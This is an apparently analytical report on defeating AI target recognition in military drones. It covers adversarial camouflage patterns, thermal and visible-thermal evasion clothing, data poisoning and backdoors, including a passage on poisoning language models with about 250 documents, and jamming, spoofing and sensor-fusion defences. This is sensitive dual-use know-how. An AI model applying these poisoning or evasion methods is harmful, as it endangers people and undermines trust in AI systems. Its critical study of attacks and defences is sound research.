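A pattern that works on screen must still work when it is printed and filmed in daylight, from a distance, by a moving camera. Du and colleagues tested this with three cars in two places. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. One pattern was a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof. Another was three printed strips on the ground around the car. They shot 5,783 video frames with patterns and 1,568 without, and compared the average detection scores.

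The table gives the share of the original score that remained for two of the cars, parked in sunlight. Lower figures mean better concealment.

| Car | Roof pattern, street | Ground strips, street | Roof pattern, car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 25% | 43% | 51% |
| White | 29% | 75% | 75% |

If a car normally scores 0.9, cutting its score to a quarter gives about 0.23, and software with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it. Cutting the score to three quarters gives 0.68, so the software would still report the car. The same kind of roof pattern could therefore hide the white car in the street and fail in the car park. A third car, blue and parked in the shade, kept only 21 per cent of its score in the car park.

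These are real effects on full-size cars, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Du and colleagues had full knowledge of the detector and computed each pattern from photographs of the street or car park where they later used it. They also did not film cars carrying sheets of random colours for comparison. In the on-screen tests, random colours on the roof cut scores by 29 per cent in the street and 51 per cent in the car park, so some of the outdoor effect may come from covering the roof.

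Woo and Lee repeated the on-screen part of this work in 2026. Strips around the car cut detection scores by 85.51 per cent, while a roof pattern cut them by 72.59 per cent. They report that the roof pattern did better outdoors, but their outdoor figures are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whom the table's caption credits, so the only evidence for the reversal is one experiment with a handful of cars. The roof pattern also did slightly better on screen when measured by average precision, which counts missed cars, false alarms and badly placed boxes together. Average precision fell from 56 per cent to 6 per cent with the roof pattern and to 7 per cent with the strips. Woo and Lee plausibly explain the outdoor result by noting that a roof pattern moves with the car and stays in view, while strips on the ground depend on exact placement and stop helping once the car drives away.

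The attack was much less successful in RAND's own flights. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone in the Californian desert, with printed patterns on the vehicle or on the ground along its route. The larger patterns had cut one model's average precision from 0.71 to 0.02 on screen, but in 22 videos they found no frame in which a printed pattern worked as intended.

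The most likely reason the desert patterns failed is scale. One pattern was computed to cover a square 48 metres wide in satellite pictures, but it was printed 1.2 metres wide, about a fortieth of that. In an on-screen check, shrinking a pattern to 89.5 per cent of its size cancelled its effect. Du and colleagues, by contrast, computed their patterns at roughly the size they would have in the scene. Most of the desert footage was also shot from 400 feet (about 120 metres), at least twice the height of the cameras in the other experiment. The desert result is good evidence that a pattern made for one scale fails at another, but weaker evidence that patterns would fail for an opponent who knows roughly how high the drones fly.

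The two RAND publications also give different accounts of what appear to be the same flights. Zhang and colleagues say that at about 100 feet the patterns caused the models to split the Jeep into two objects, but that this effect disappeared higher up. Hartnett and colleagues, all of whom also worked on the other report, describe no such success. The split may not count as the patterns working as intended, since the software still detected something there.

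Shrestha and colleagues measured which colours their printer could produce, computed a pattern from those colours, and stuck printed decals on two die-cast toy vehicles. They photographed each vehicle with and without its decal, at distances that imitated a drone's view of a full-size one. Of 24 pairs of photographs, 21 matched the heights used in their simulation. In those 21 pairs, the detector found the vehicle in every photograph without the decal, and the decal did not hide it in any of the others.

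The true success rate could be above zero even though all 21 attempts failed. If the rate were p, the chance of 21 failures would be (1 − p)²¹, which is 5 per cent when p is 0.133. Shrestha and colleagues therefore give 13.3 per cent as an upper bound, with 95 per cent confidence. Their simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, which is within that bound, so the test can't show that the decals worked worse in print than on screen. The bound may also be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one observation, the same calculation gives a bound of about 35 per cent.

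The only decal that hid a vehicle was in one of the closest photographs, taken from outside the range of simulated heights. That fits the simulation, where success against the segmentation model fell from 69 per cent at 19 to 30 metres to 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors. They also cite Hartnett and colleagues and Woo and Lee as two independent studies that agree with theirs, but Woo and Lee's outdoor data come from Du and colleagues, who concluded that printed patterns are a realistic threat.

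In their simulation, they also put an ordinary cargo marking of the same size on each vehicle for comparison. Against four box-drawing detectors, the computed patterns hid vehicles in 3 to 7 per cent of cases, but the plain marking alone produced between half and nine tenths of that effect. Without such a comparison, a success rate may mostly measure the effect of putting any marking on a vehicle.

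### Infrared, radar and models that use text

The best-controlled physical test used thermal cameras. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed squares of aerogel, a light insulating material, inside ordinary-looking clothes. The squares appear dark in a thermal image, and a computer had chosen their positions to defeat a person detector. The clothes hid their wearers from the detector in 80 per cent of cases indoors and 77 per cent outdoors. With the squares placed at random, the figures were 27 and 23 per cent, so most of the effect came from the computed layout.

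That experiment involved people, and a vehicle is harder to cover because its engine heats some panels far more than others. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out that hot or cold materials can't directly reproduce a printed texture, so an opponent can't reuse a colour pattern either. *AdvDyn* (2026) notes that fixed infrared patterns also lose their sharp edges and drift in temperature. It proposes a surface that uses electricity to change how strongly it radiates, without changing its temperature.

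RAND's evidence on radar comes from a simulation. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find military vehicles in synthetic aperture radar pictures, which a moving radar builds up from many echoes. They added the computed reflection of a small metal corner reflector to the centre of each vehicle. Average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent, but reflectors scattered elsewhere in the scene had no effect. Retraining the model on pictures with reflectors brought it back to 56 per cent. A real reflector would also show up as a bright spot, which might draw attention to the vehicle it was meant to hide.

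Models that connect pictures with text can also be misled by writing in the scene. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on an apple, and the company's CLIP model labelled the apple an iPod. Shrestha and colleagues tested a related model that searches a picture for whatever a user describes in words. In simulation, when the request was for "a car", computed patterns defeated the model in 43 to 56 per cent of cases, and an ordinary cargo marking did so in 33 per cent. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model with a wider vocabulary is harder to deceive.

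### Whether ordinary concealment is cheaper

Zhang and colleagues concluded that computed patterns pose less of a risk to the US military than academic research implies, because an opponent can often hide more cheaply and reliably by other means. They estimate that a pattern would have to be at least as large as a football field to affect a surveillance aircraft 250 kilometres away, which is too large for anything that moves. They add that the opponent can't choose the camera's angle, and that video gives the software many chances to detect a vehicle. At 30 frames per second, even a pattern that works in 99 per cent of frames would fail once every 3.3 seconds on average, which they consider often enough for a well-designed program to follow the vehicle.

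The point about size is convincing for distant surveillance but much weaker for a small attack drone, which may search from 50 metres and then fly closer. The point about video depends on how the software builds its tracks. If it needs three detections within ten frames, isolated detections one hundred frames apart would almost never start a track. But in real video the pattern would probably fail for several frames in a row, for instance whenever the drone passed through an angle at which it didn't work, and those detections would be enough to start one.

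The report's clearest evidence that simple methods can work better than computed patterns comes from a test of a system that identifies speakers. The system was right 82 per cent of the time on clean recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70 per cent with carefully computed noise, 56 per cent with plain static and 32 per cent with a lower sampling rate. The report contains no similar comparison between computed patterns and nets or paint on a vehicle, so the claim that ordinary concealment is cheaper for vehicles remains a judgement, though a reasonable one.

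*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, also challenges the cost argument, by building the computed pattern into camouflage that an army would print anyway. The method starts with a fixed set of military colours, and a computer changes only the shapes of the patches. The result looks like ordinary splinter camouflage. In tests on computer-generated people, a detector's average precision was 0.59 to 0.70 with random patterns in the same colours and 0.26 to 0.29 with the computed ones. The computed patterns also worked, to varying degrees, on related detectors that had not been used to compute them.

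If such a uniform costs no more than a normal one, the opponent doesn't have to choose between computed and ordinary camouflage. But the Fraunhofer patterns worked well only when they covered all of a person's clothes. Pasted over people as a simple patch, they lowered average precision by no more than 0.06 compared with random patterns. Changing the colours largely removed the effect, which suggests that fading and mud could weaken it too. The Fraunhofer researchers acknowledge that they did no physical tests.

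Yan and colleagues printed their pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed one wearer from a drone. They report that the clothes kept working as the wearer's pose and distance changed, but they give the success rates only as a graph, without the number of frames, and describe no comparison with ordinary camouflage clothing. They judged how well the clothes blended in by comparing colours, not by asking people to look for the wearer.

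RAND's conclusion therefore still holds best for vehicles seen from high up or far away. It is less secure than it was in 2022 for soldiers under low-flying drones, although a test of one person in one set of clothes is weak evidence.

### Poisoned data and planted triggers

The crudest form of poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, which ordinary testing is likely to reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the model performs normally until a particular trigger appears, such as a symbol on a vehicle's roof, and then makes the mistake the opponent has chosen.

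To plant a backdoor, an opponent needs access to something the developer will train on or build on, such as a public collection of images, the work of a labelling contractor, or a ready-made model. Ready-made models matter because developers rarely start from nothing. Du and colleagues, Woo and Lee, and Hartnett and colleagues all took detectors already trained on a public collection of everyday photographs and trained them further on aerial pictures. Hartnett and colleagues expect many practical systems to be built the same way. A backdoor in the original model could survive that further training, and the military developer might never see the images that caused it.

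An opponent can also poison training data during a war if the deployer retrains its model on battlefield footage, because the opponent helps to arrange the scenes in that footage. If analysts label convincing dummies as real launchers, the next version of the model will learn their mistake. The opponent has less control than it would with access to the developer's files, since it can't choose the labels or know which footage the developer will use.

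Suppose a developer has 20,000 pictures of tanks, and an opponent adds a small white triangle to 200 of them and changes their labels to "lorry". The model learns what tanks look like from the other 19,800 and also learns that a triangle means "lorry". It would then pass a test on 5,000 clean pictures, because none of them contains a triangle. Testing it on pictures set aside from the original collection may be worse, because about one in a hundred of those tank pictures would contain a triangle and a false label, and the test would count the model's mistake as a correct answer. To find the fault, a tester would have to try the right mark, and there are countless possible marks.

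In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a traffic-sign detector with a backdoor that made it read stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small sticker was present. It misread most of the marked signs, including a real stop sign with a yellow sticky note, while its accuracy on unmarked signs barely changed.

An attacker may need very little bad data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted documents that taught language models of four sizes to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. In this experiment, success depended on the number of bad documents rather than their share of the data. Many people had assumed that an opponent would need to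 control a fixed percentage, in which case a larger collection would offer some protection.

Alber, Yang and colleagues also found, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), that replacing 0.001 per cent of a model's training text with medical misinformation made it more likely to give harmful answers. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical tests.

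Both 2025 studies concern text, so the figure of 250 does not apply directly to a tank detector. Military image collections are also far smaller than the text used to train a language model. Du and colleagues trained their car detector on about 20,000 pictures. Poisoning 250 of those would affect more than 1 per cent of the set, and a careful person checking labels might notice that many. The studies still undermine the assumption that a developer can dilute poisoned data by adding more clean data.

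A backdoor also has drawbacks for the opponent. The trigger has to be visible to the weapon's camera, so a small mark that works in a close-up may disappear at 60 metres, as a computed pattern does. The opponent has to act months or years before the battle, often without knowing which data or model the developer will finally use, and later retraining may weaken the backdoor. Testing the trigger in combat could reveal it. But if the backdoor survives, the opponent needs neither a captured weapon nor a substitute model, because it already knows which mark will make the weapon fail.

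## Jamming, false signals and the move to onboard guidance

An opponent has to know something about the recognition model to compute a pattern or plant a backdoor. Jamming a radio link takes much less knowledge, because the opponent only has to transmit a strong enough signal on roughly the right frequencies. CSIS describes dependence on a link to the operator as the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. Ukraine and Russia have both responded by moving some of the operator's work onto the drone, which helps against jamming but makes the drone rely more on its camera.

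### How a jammer overpowers a link

A small attack drone usually has two radio links, one carrying the operator's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. Maksym Teftul, who manages electronic warfare products at the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries, says in RBC-Ukraine's *Штучний інтелект та "автопілот"* (2026) that blocking either link neutralises the drone.

A receiver can pick out a signal only while it is strong enough compared with the background noise, and a jammer adds noise. In open space, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the jammer and the operator use equal antennas on the same frequency, the drone receives them in this proportion:

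jamming-to-signal ratio = (Pj / Ps) · (ds / dj)²

Pj is the jammer's power and Ps the operator's, ds is the distance from the operator to the drone, and dj is the distance from the jammer to the drone. Suppose the drone is 10 km from an operator sending 1 watt and 1 km from a jammer beside the target sending 10 watts. The ratio is 10 × 10², or 1,000, with a factor of 10 from the jammer's extra power and a factor of 100 from its closeness. An operator who also switched to 10 watts would still face a ratio of 100. Halving the drone's distance to the jammer roughly quadruples the ratio, so the link tends to fail just as the drone nears the defended target.

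The video link is harder for this jammer to block, because the receiver is with the operator, 11 km from the jammer. If the drone transmits its video at 1 watt, the ratio at the receiver is about 8.

Taken literally, the formula greatly overstates the reach of jammers. On a straight line between the two transmitters, the 10-watt jammer's signal would be as strong as the operator's about 8.4 km from the jammer. Yet CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study based on dozens of interviews, says that portable Russian jammers protect a radius of only 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings block some of the jamming, and operators can aim their antennas at the drone. A jammer also has to spread its power over more frequencies if the link's exact frequency is unknown. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for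 the Australian Army, reports that drones in Ukraine used two main control bands in 2023 but later spread across about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. If a jammer covers all 900 megahertz evenly and the link occupies one of them, only a nine-hundredth of the jamming falls on the link, and the ratio of 1,000 drops to 1.1. Jammers of 50 watts and more, which RBC-Ukraine says are in use, would raise that ratio at least fivefold.

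Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian team whose pilots steered attack drones by video. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reports that enemy jamming caused 31 per cent of the team's sorties to fail. About 3 per cent more failed because Ukrainian forces had switched on their own jammers without warning the team. Even without jamming, drones lost their link when they descended behind a hill or a tall building.

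### False positions and blinded sensors

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. A false signal that shifts one arrival time by a millionth of a second changes the measured distance to that satellite by 300 metres, because radio waves travel that far in that time. If the opponent shifts all the times consistently, the receiver calculates a believable but wrong position. The true signals are easy to overpower because the satellites are about 20,000 km away. Distance alone weakens their signals four million times as much as it weakens a signal sent from 10 km.

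An opponent can also spoof the operator's commands. An officer in Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defence Brigade, quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), says his unit poses as the original operator and sends Russian drones false commands. Good encryption makes this much harder, but it doesn't prevent jamming, because the drone still has to receive the encrypted command.

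Some drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing their camera's view with a stored map. Iryna Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) that the company uses this method to make a final correction near the target. The opponent can interfere with the camera instead. According to RBC-Ukraine, Ukrainian electronic warfare already suppresses the optical navigation of Russian cruise missiles, as well as the radio altimeters that measure their height.

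Blinding damages the picture that the recognition model needs, whereas jamming disrupts a link and spoofing falsifies a position. Each pixel of a camera collects light up to a limit, beyond which it records only white. A bright enough beam into the lens can turn a whole block of pixels white and hide any lorry in that part of the picture. A laser sensor measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulses. An opponent can mask the echo with stronger light or send back a false one, and a false echo that arrives a millionth of a second early makes an object seem 150 metres closer.

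To blind a drone's camera, the opponent has to find the drone and keep a narrow beam on its lens, whereas a radio jammer covers the whole area around it and its operator doesn't have to locate anything. Blinding is also easier to detect than a well-made false position signal, which looks like a normal reading. The drone's software can check the image for a white patch and break off the attack if it finds one.

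### Target lock, step by step

Russia and Ukraine have been working on machine vision for drones since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). RBC-Ukraine dates the mass use of small jammers to the end of 2023. Ukraine began buying AI-enhanced drones in 2024, but the 10,000 it ordered were only about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. By August 2026 many Ukrainian drones had target lock, the most common form of onboard terminal guidance, according to an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment quoted in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

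CSIS describes VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian target-lock system for drones. The pilot flies the drone by video and watches an on-screen signal-to-noise reading. If jamming starts before the pilot has found a target, a "cruise control" mode can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area.

Once the pilot finds and marks a target, the software takes over the steering. Typically, such a tracker stores the marked patch of the image, looks for the closest match near the same place in the next frame, and steers to keep that match in the centre. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, showed CSIS a version in which one algorithm follows the target, a second flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. The pilot can still adjust the aim while the link lasts, for example towards a tank's thinner armour, and the drone continues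 on its own if the link fails.

A drone flying at 100 km/h takes about 11 seconds to cross the last 300 metres. In that time a lorry doing 80 km/h moves 240 metres, so a drone that only flew straight would miss it by a wide margin.

The pilot also has to mark the target before the drone enters the jammed area. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde. DroneXL (2026) reports that a newer drone with the company's system can lock on from up to 1,000 metres. The opponent needs about four times the power to double the radius of a jammed area, so countering a longer lock range by jamming alone takes much more power.

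Under the US directive, a drone with target lock is semi-autonomous, because a person has selected the individual target. A simple tracker can follow a target without identifying it. Once a pilot has marked one of Russia's striped lorries, the bold paint could make the lorry easier to track.

Target lock is also useful when a drone loses its connection for reasons other than jamming. El HuffPost notes that the Hornet drone communicates through Starlink satellites and can lose its connection in a steep dive, when its antenna no longer points at them.

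### Hit rates with and without target lock

Most published hit rates come from people who use or sell these systems. Defence Matters reports a claim by The Fourth Law, and *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reports much the same claim for a later drone.

| Who supplied the figure | Date | Without onboard guidance | With onboard guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
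| Ukrainian units and companies interviewed by CSIS | March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Jajcay, from one team's sorties | June 2025 | 43% | no figure |
| Le Monde, from early tests of TFL-1, via RBC-Ukraine | November 2025 | no figure | 10 hits in 10 launches |
| The Fourth Law and a partner company, via Smith | April 2026 | no figure | 2 to 4 times as effective |

CSIS says that several interviewees from different organisations agreed on its figures, but it does not describe a trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software. The size of the gain also depends on the pilots' skill. Elsewhere in the study, operators put the success rate of highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 per cent. For them, a rate of 70 to 80 per cent would be an improvement of 1.4 to 2.7 times, which is less than CSIS's headline figure of three to four times.

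Jajcay's record offers a rough check. Of all the team's sorties, 43 per cent hit their target and enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent, so the success rate among the rest was 62 per cent. If target lock had saved all the jammed drones and they had then done as well as the others, the overall rate would also have been 62 per cent. If all of them had hit, it would have been only 74 per cent. To raise the rate further, target lock would also have to correct pilots' mistakes, which it may do. The 43 per cent excludes missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. Including them lowers the rate to between 20 and 30 per cent, closer to CSIS's starting figure, but target lock would not have made all of those missions possible.

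Ten hits in ten launches is not conclusive, because a system with a true hit rate of 74 per cent would manage it about one time in 20. Defence Matters points out that nobody had published independent test data for the module. CSIS says current systems strike within a "reasonable impact radius", so a hit may disable a tank without destroying it.

The evidence therefore supports a substantial gain where jamming is heavy or pilots are inexperienced, but not a dependable multiplier. None of these figures measures how often the pilot marked a decoy as the target.

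### Drones that select their own targets

A drone with target lock still needs a link until a person has found and marked the target. A drone that selects the target itself needs no link, so it can fly without transmitting anything.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had used AI to pick its final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence, which came from Ukrainian officials and specialists. The drones had cameras and Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. The minicomputer's contents were not encrypted, so the specialists could view stored pictures of the terrain and code that they said showed what the drone had learned to attack.

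According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it was meant to find propane tanks, but it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded. If that is right, the immediate cause was poor steering rather than a misidentified object.

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* (2026) notes that a missing antenna does not prove that a drone selects its own target, because the drone could be following a programmed route. The code is the most direct evidence, but the public has only the Ukrainian specialists' description of it. Reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographed computers were its own. However, Meduza points out that the newspaper's article does not show the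 wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

Many other outlets covered the strike, including Semafor (*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, 2026), but they relied on the same newspaper report. The best separate source is a DSnews (2026) report from 3 July, three days before the attack. In it, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's president, said Russia had begun using autonomous Molniya drones on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. 24 Kanal (2026) adds that drone detectors do not work against this version, presumably because the detectors rely on radio signals. Beskrestnov's statement supports the claim that such drones were in use there, but it can't confirm what happened in the strike, and it also comes from the Ukrainian side.

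The description "fully autonomous" is also questionable. A person selected the petrol station, and the software reportedly chose an object within it. The semi-autonomous CBU-105 bomb works similarly. The drone would fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system much better if it would have attacked any propane tank it came across.

Ukraine is working on similar drones. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the newspaper that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. If the report is true, the test came two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike.

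### What the deployer gives up

A pilot who sees a sagging dummy or a bus full of passengers can turn the drone away. Once the pilot no longer sees the picture, nobody can correct the software's mistake. In an invented example, a deployer sends 100 drones to an area with equal numbers of military vehicles and other objects that look like them from the air, such as dummies or civilian lorries. A pilot close to the target picks correctly nine times in ten, and a pilot who has to choose from further away does so eight times in ten. The software can't tell the military vehicles from the other objects.

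| Method | Drones that get through | Military vehicles hit | Other objects hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers all the way | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Pilot marks the target, then the drone flies alone | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| Software selects the target | 90 | 45 | 45 |

The self-selecting drones destroy more military vehicles than the piloted ones, but they also hit 11 times as many wrong objects. If their software were as accurate as the distant pilot, they would hit 72 military vehicles and 18 wrong objects, and would arguably be the best of the three methods. The choice therefore depends on how well the software recognises targets when the opponent is trying to deceive it.

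CSIS is inconsistent on whether AI can counter decoys and camouflage. In the summary of its 2025 study, it says that AI counters decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye, but it later lists them among the most pressing problems for target recognition and says that they confuse algorithms and people alike. It gives no error rates for either. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted by UNN, says that target-recognition software compares camera images with stored examples but does not understand the situation as an operator does.

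With target lock, the pilot still chooses the target, but the choice is harder when the lock is made from further away. Suppose a camera spreads 1,280 pixels across a 60-degree view. A seven-metre lorry seen from the side is about 78 pixels wide at 100 metres but only 8 at 1,000 metres. A camera with a narrower view would show more detail, but over a smaller area. An opponent who extends the jammed area forces the pilot to choose from further away, which can make decoys more effective even against human pilots.

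The intact Molniya drones illustrate the risk from captured weapons, since Ukrainian specialists could learn what the drones were looking for. CSIS says Ukrainian companies encrypt their onboard software to make this harder. According to Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat* (2026), people in Zaporizhzhia have hung plastic sheets at different angles around petrol station tanks to mislead the drones' cameras. Jamming would not work against these drones because they have no link to cut.

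### Keeping the pilot on a cable

A fibre-optic cable protects a drone from jamming while keeping a pilot in control. The drone unwinds a hair-thin glass fibre behind it, which carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. The link uses no radio, so the opponent cannot jam it or locate the drone by its transmissions. The pilot sees a steady picture until impact and can break off the attack at the last moment.

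Molloy traces the first documented Russian use to March 2024. The typical range was 15 to 25 km by January 2026, and later reports put it at 40 to 50 km. One soldier told Molloy that his side often sends one drone to destroy the jammer before sending the others.

The cable also has drawbacks. The spool is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive, and the fibre can catch on trees. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, drones had to fly so slowly to avoid snags that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Jajcay adds that a pilot can't easily circle a target or double back without tangling the line.

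Cost may limit control by cable more than physics does. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50 km spool of cable has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, enough to buy seven of the cheapest radio-controlled drones. The Fourth Law's guidance module cost $50 to $100 when CSIS spoke to the company. A deployer that needs thousands of drones a week has a strong financial reason to choose onboard guidance, even where a cable would give the pilot better control.

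### When the link drops

Every remotely piloted drone needs a rule for what to do when it loses its link. RBC-Ukraine lists returning to base, landing, hovering and falling out of control among the possible results. Jamming triggers the rule, so an opponent who learns it can partly control the drone without breaking into its software.

The unit near Kyiv that sends false commands does this too. Some Russian drones turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. The unit jams such a drone until it turns back, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. The drone follows its programming correctly throughout. Limiting the number of returns would stop this trick, but the deployer would then have to decide what the drone should do after the last one.

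A drone that flies home when jammed may lead the opponent to its crew. If it navigates by satellite, the opponent can also combine jamming with a false position signal, so that the drone flies to the wrong place. If the drone lands instead, the opponent may capture its recognition model intact, and if it hovers, it is easy to shoot. Self-destruction protects the model, but it lets the opponent destroy every drone within range of a jammer without hitting any of them.

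Continuing the attack when a drone loses its link is the best response to jamming, but also the most dangerous one if the target is wrong. Suppose a pilot marks a lorry from 800 metres and realises at 400 metres that it is carrying civilians. The pilot can steer the drone away if the link still works, but if jamming has already cut it, the drone will go on to hit the lorry.

The deployer can vary the rule with the stage of the flight, so that a drone turns back if it loses the link before a pilot has marked a target and carries on if it loses the link afterwards. The first version of the US directive, in 2012, similarly required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform should not, after losing communications, select and attack targets that no authorised operator had already selected. This rules out switching from target lock to independent search when jamming begins, but it still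 allows the attack on the lorry.

A partly random response would be harder to exploit, but it would also make the drone less predictable for the deployer's own troops. A time limit on the lock is more practical. If the drone has not reached the marked target within, say, 20 seconds, it drops the lock and flies to a safe area. The opponent can still waste the drone by hiding the target for long enough, but the drone does not search for another target.

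## Defences: several sensors, human review and fast updates

Rules for handling a lost radio link help only when the opponent attacks the radio. A deployer can counter camouflage, decoys and computed patterns by adding sensors, hardening the recognition model, having a person check its results, or updating the software faster than the opponent changes tactics. Some of these defences reduce one kind of error by increasing another.

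### Two sensors that fail together

Sensor fusion means combining readings from different kinds of sensor before deciding what an object is. Suppose a drone has a daylight camera and a thermal camera, and a decoy tank has a 20 per cent chance of fooling each. If the errors are independent, meaning that fooling one camera doesn't change the chance of fooling the other, a drone that attacks only when both cameras report a tank would attack 4 per cent of the decoys (0.2 × 0.2), compared with 20 per cent if it relied on one camera.

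But this rule also makes tanks easier to hide, because the drone misses a tank whenever either camera fails. If camouflage defeats each camera with probability 0.2, this happens 1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent of the time. The table compares the possible rules, again assuming independent errors.

| Rule for accepting a target | Camouflaged tanks missed | Decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 20% | 20% |
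| Both of two sensors report a tank | 36% | 4% |
| Either of two sensors reports a tank | 4% | 36% |
| At least two of three sensors report a tank | 10% | 10% |

When decoys are built to fool both daylight and thermal cameras, the two cameras' errors are no longer independent. Suppose each camera mistakes 20 out of 100 decoys for real targets, and 4 decoys fool both by chance. The opponent then puts heaters in the 20 decoys that fool the daylight camera, and the thermal camera now accepts 18 of those and 2 of the other 80. Each camera still accepts 20 decoys, so testing them separately would not reveal that the number fooling both has risen from 4 to 18.

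If two sensors each fail with probability p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both fail is p² + ρ·p(1 − p). When p is 0.2, this chance rises from 4 per cent if ρ is 0 to 20 per cent if ρ is 1. In the example with heaters, ρ is 0.875. A review, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), therefore recommends testing visible and infrared sensors together.

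An opponent can also hide from visible-light and thermal cameras at once. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, using a shirt and trousers made of printed fabric, which confuses a daylight camera, and aluminium film, which changes the thermal image. A computer chose the material for each small square. Five volunteers wore these or ordinary clothes at distances of 2 to 15 metres, indoors and outdoors. Detectors that combined visible and thermal images missed people in the computer-designed clothes 74 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for ordinary clothes and 15 to 22 per cent for clothes with the materials laid out at random.

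The random layout shows that the effect came from the computed arrangement. But the researchers had full knowledge of the detectors, and a drone 60 metres up would capture much less detail. In on-screen tests, a pattern computed against several fusion designs also worked on four detectors not used in the computation, hiding the wearer in 76 to 99 per cent of cases.

Fusion also offers little protection if the software relies mainly on one sensor. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five programs on recorded driving data, disturbing one sensor at a time. Blurring or distorting the camera images badly degraded the results, while disturbing the radar data did much less harm. The programs took most of their detail from the camera and filtered the sparse radar readings or gave them little weight. An opponent can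 therefore defeat most of such a system by blinding its camera, even if the radar still works.

Data from the sensors must also be synchronised. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports that delaying the data from a lidar, or laser distance sensor, by one frame cut the precision of a fused detector by 88.5 per cent. An opponent on the ground would struggle to cause such a delay inside a munition, but poor synchronisation could cause it without enemy action. Even a short delay can matter, because a drone flying at 100 km/h moves almost three metres in a tenth of a second.

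### RAND's case for optical, radar and radio data

In their RAND report, Zhang and colleagues imagine a search for a valuable enemy asset using optical images, radar images and intercepted radio signals. People can study only a small share of this material, so software scans all of it, combines the detections and sends positive results to human reviewers. A printed pattern would not affect the radar images or the intercepted signals, so the opponent would have to falsify all three sources at once.

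The RAND researchers studied attacks on each kind of data separately and did not test this argument on a combined system. They wrote in 2022 that adversarial attacks were limited to one kind of sensor, but *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, lists a 2021 experiment with solid objects that both a camera and a lidar failed to detect. Still, one cover that defeats optical, radar and radio collection is probably harder to make than clothing that defeats two kinds of camera.

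The opponent may not need such a cover, because a launcher with its radio off produces no signals to intercept. If the deployer requires two of the three sources to agree, the optical and radar systems must then both detect the launcher. With the probabilities in the table, the share of missed targets rises from 10 to 36 per cent.

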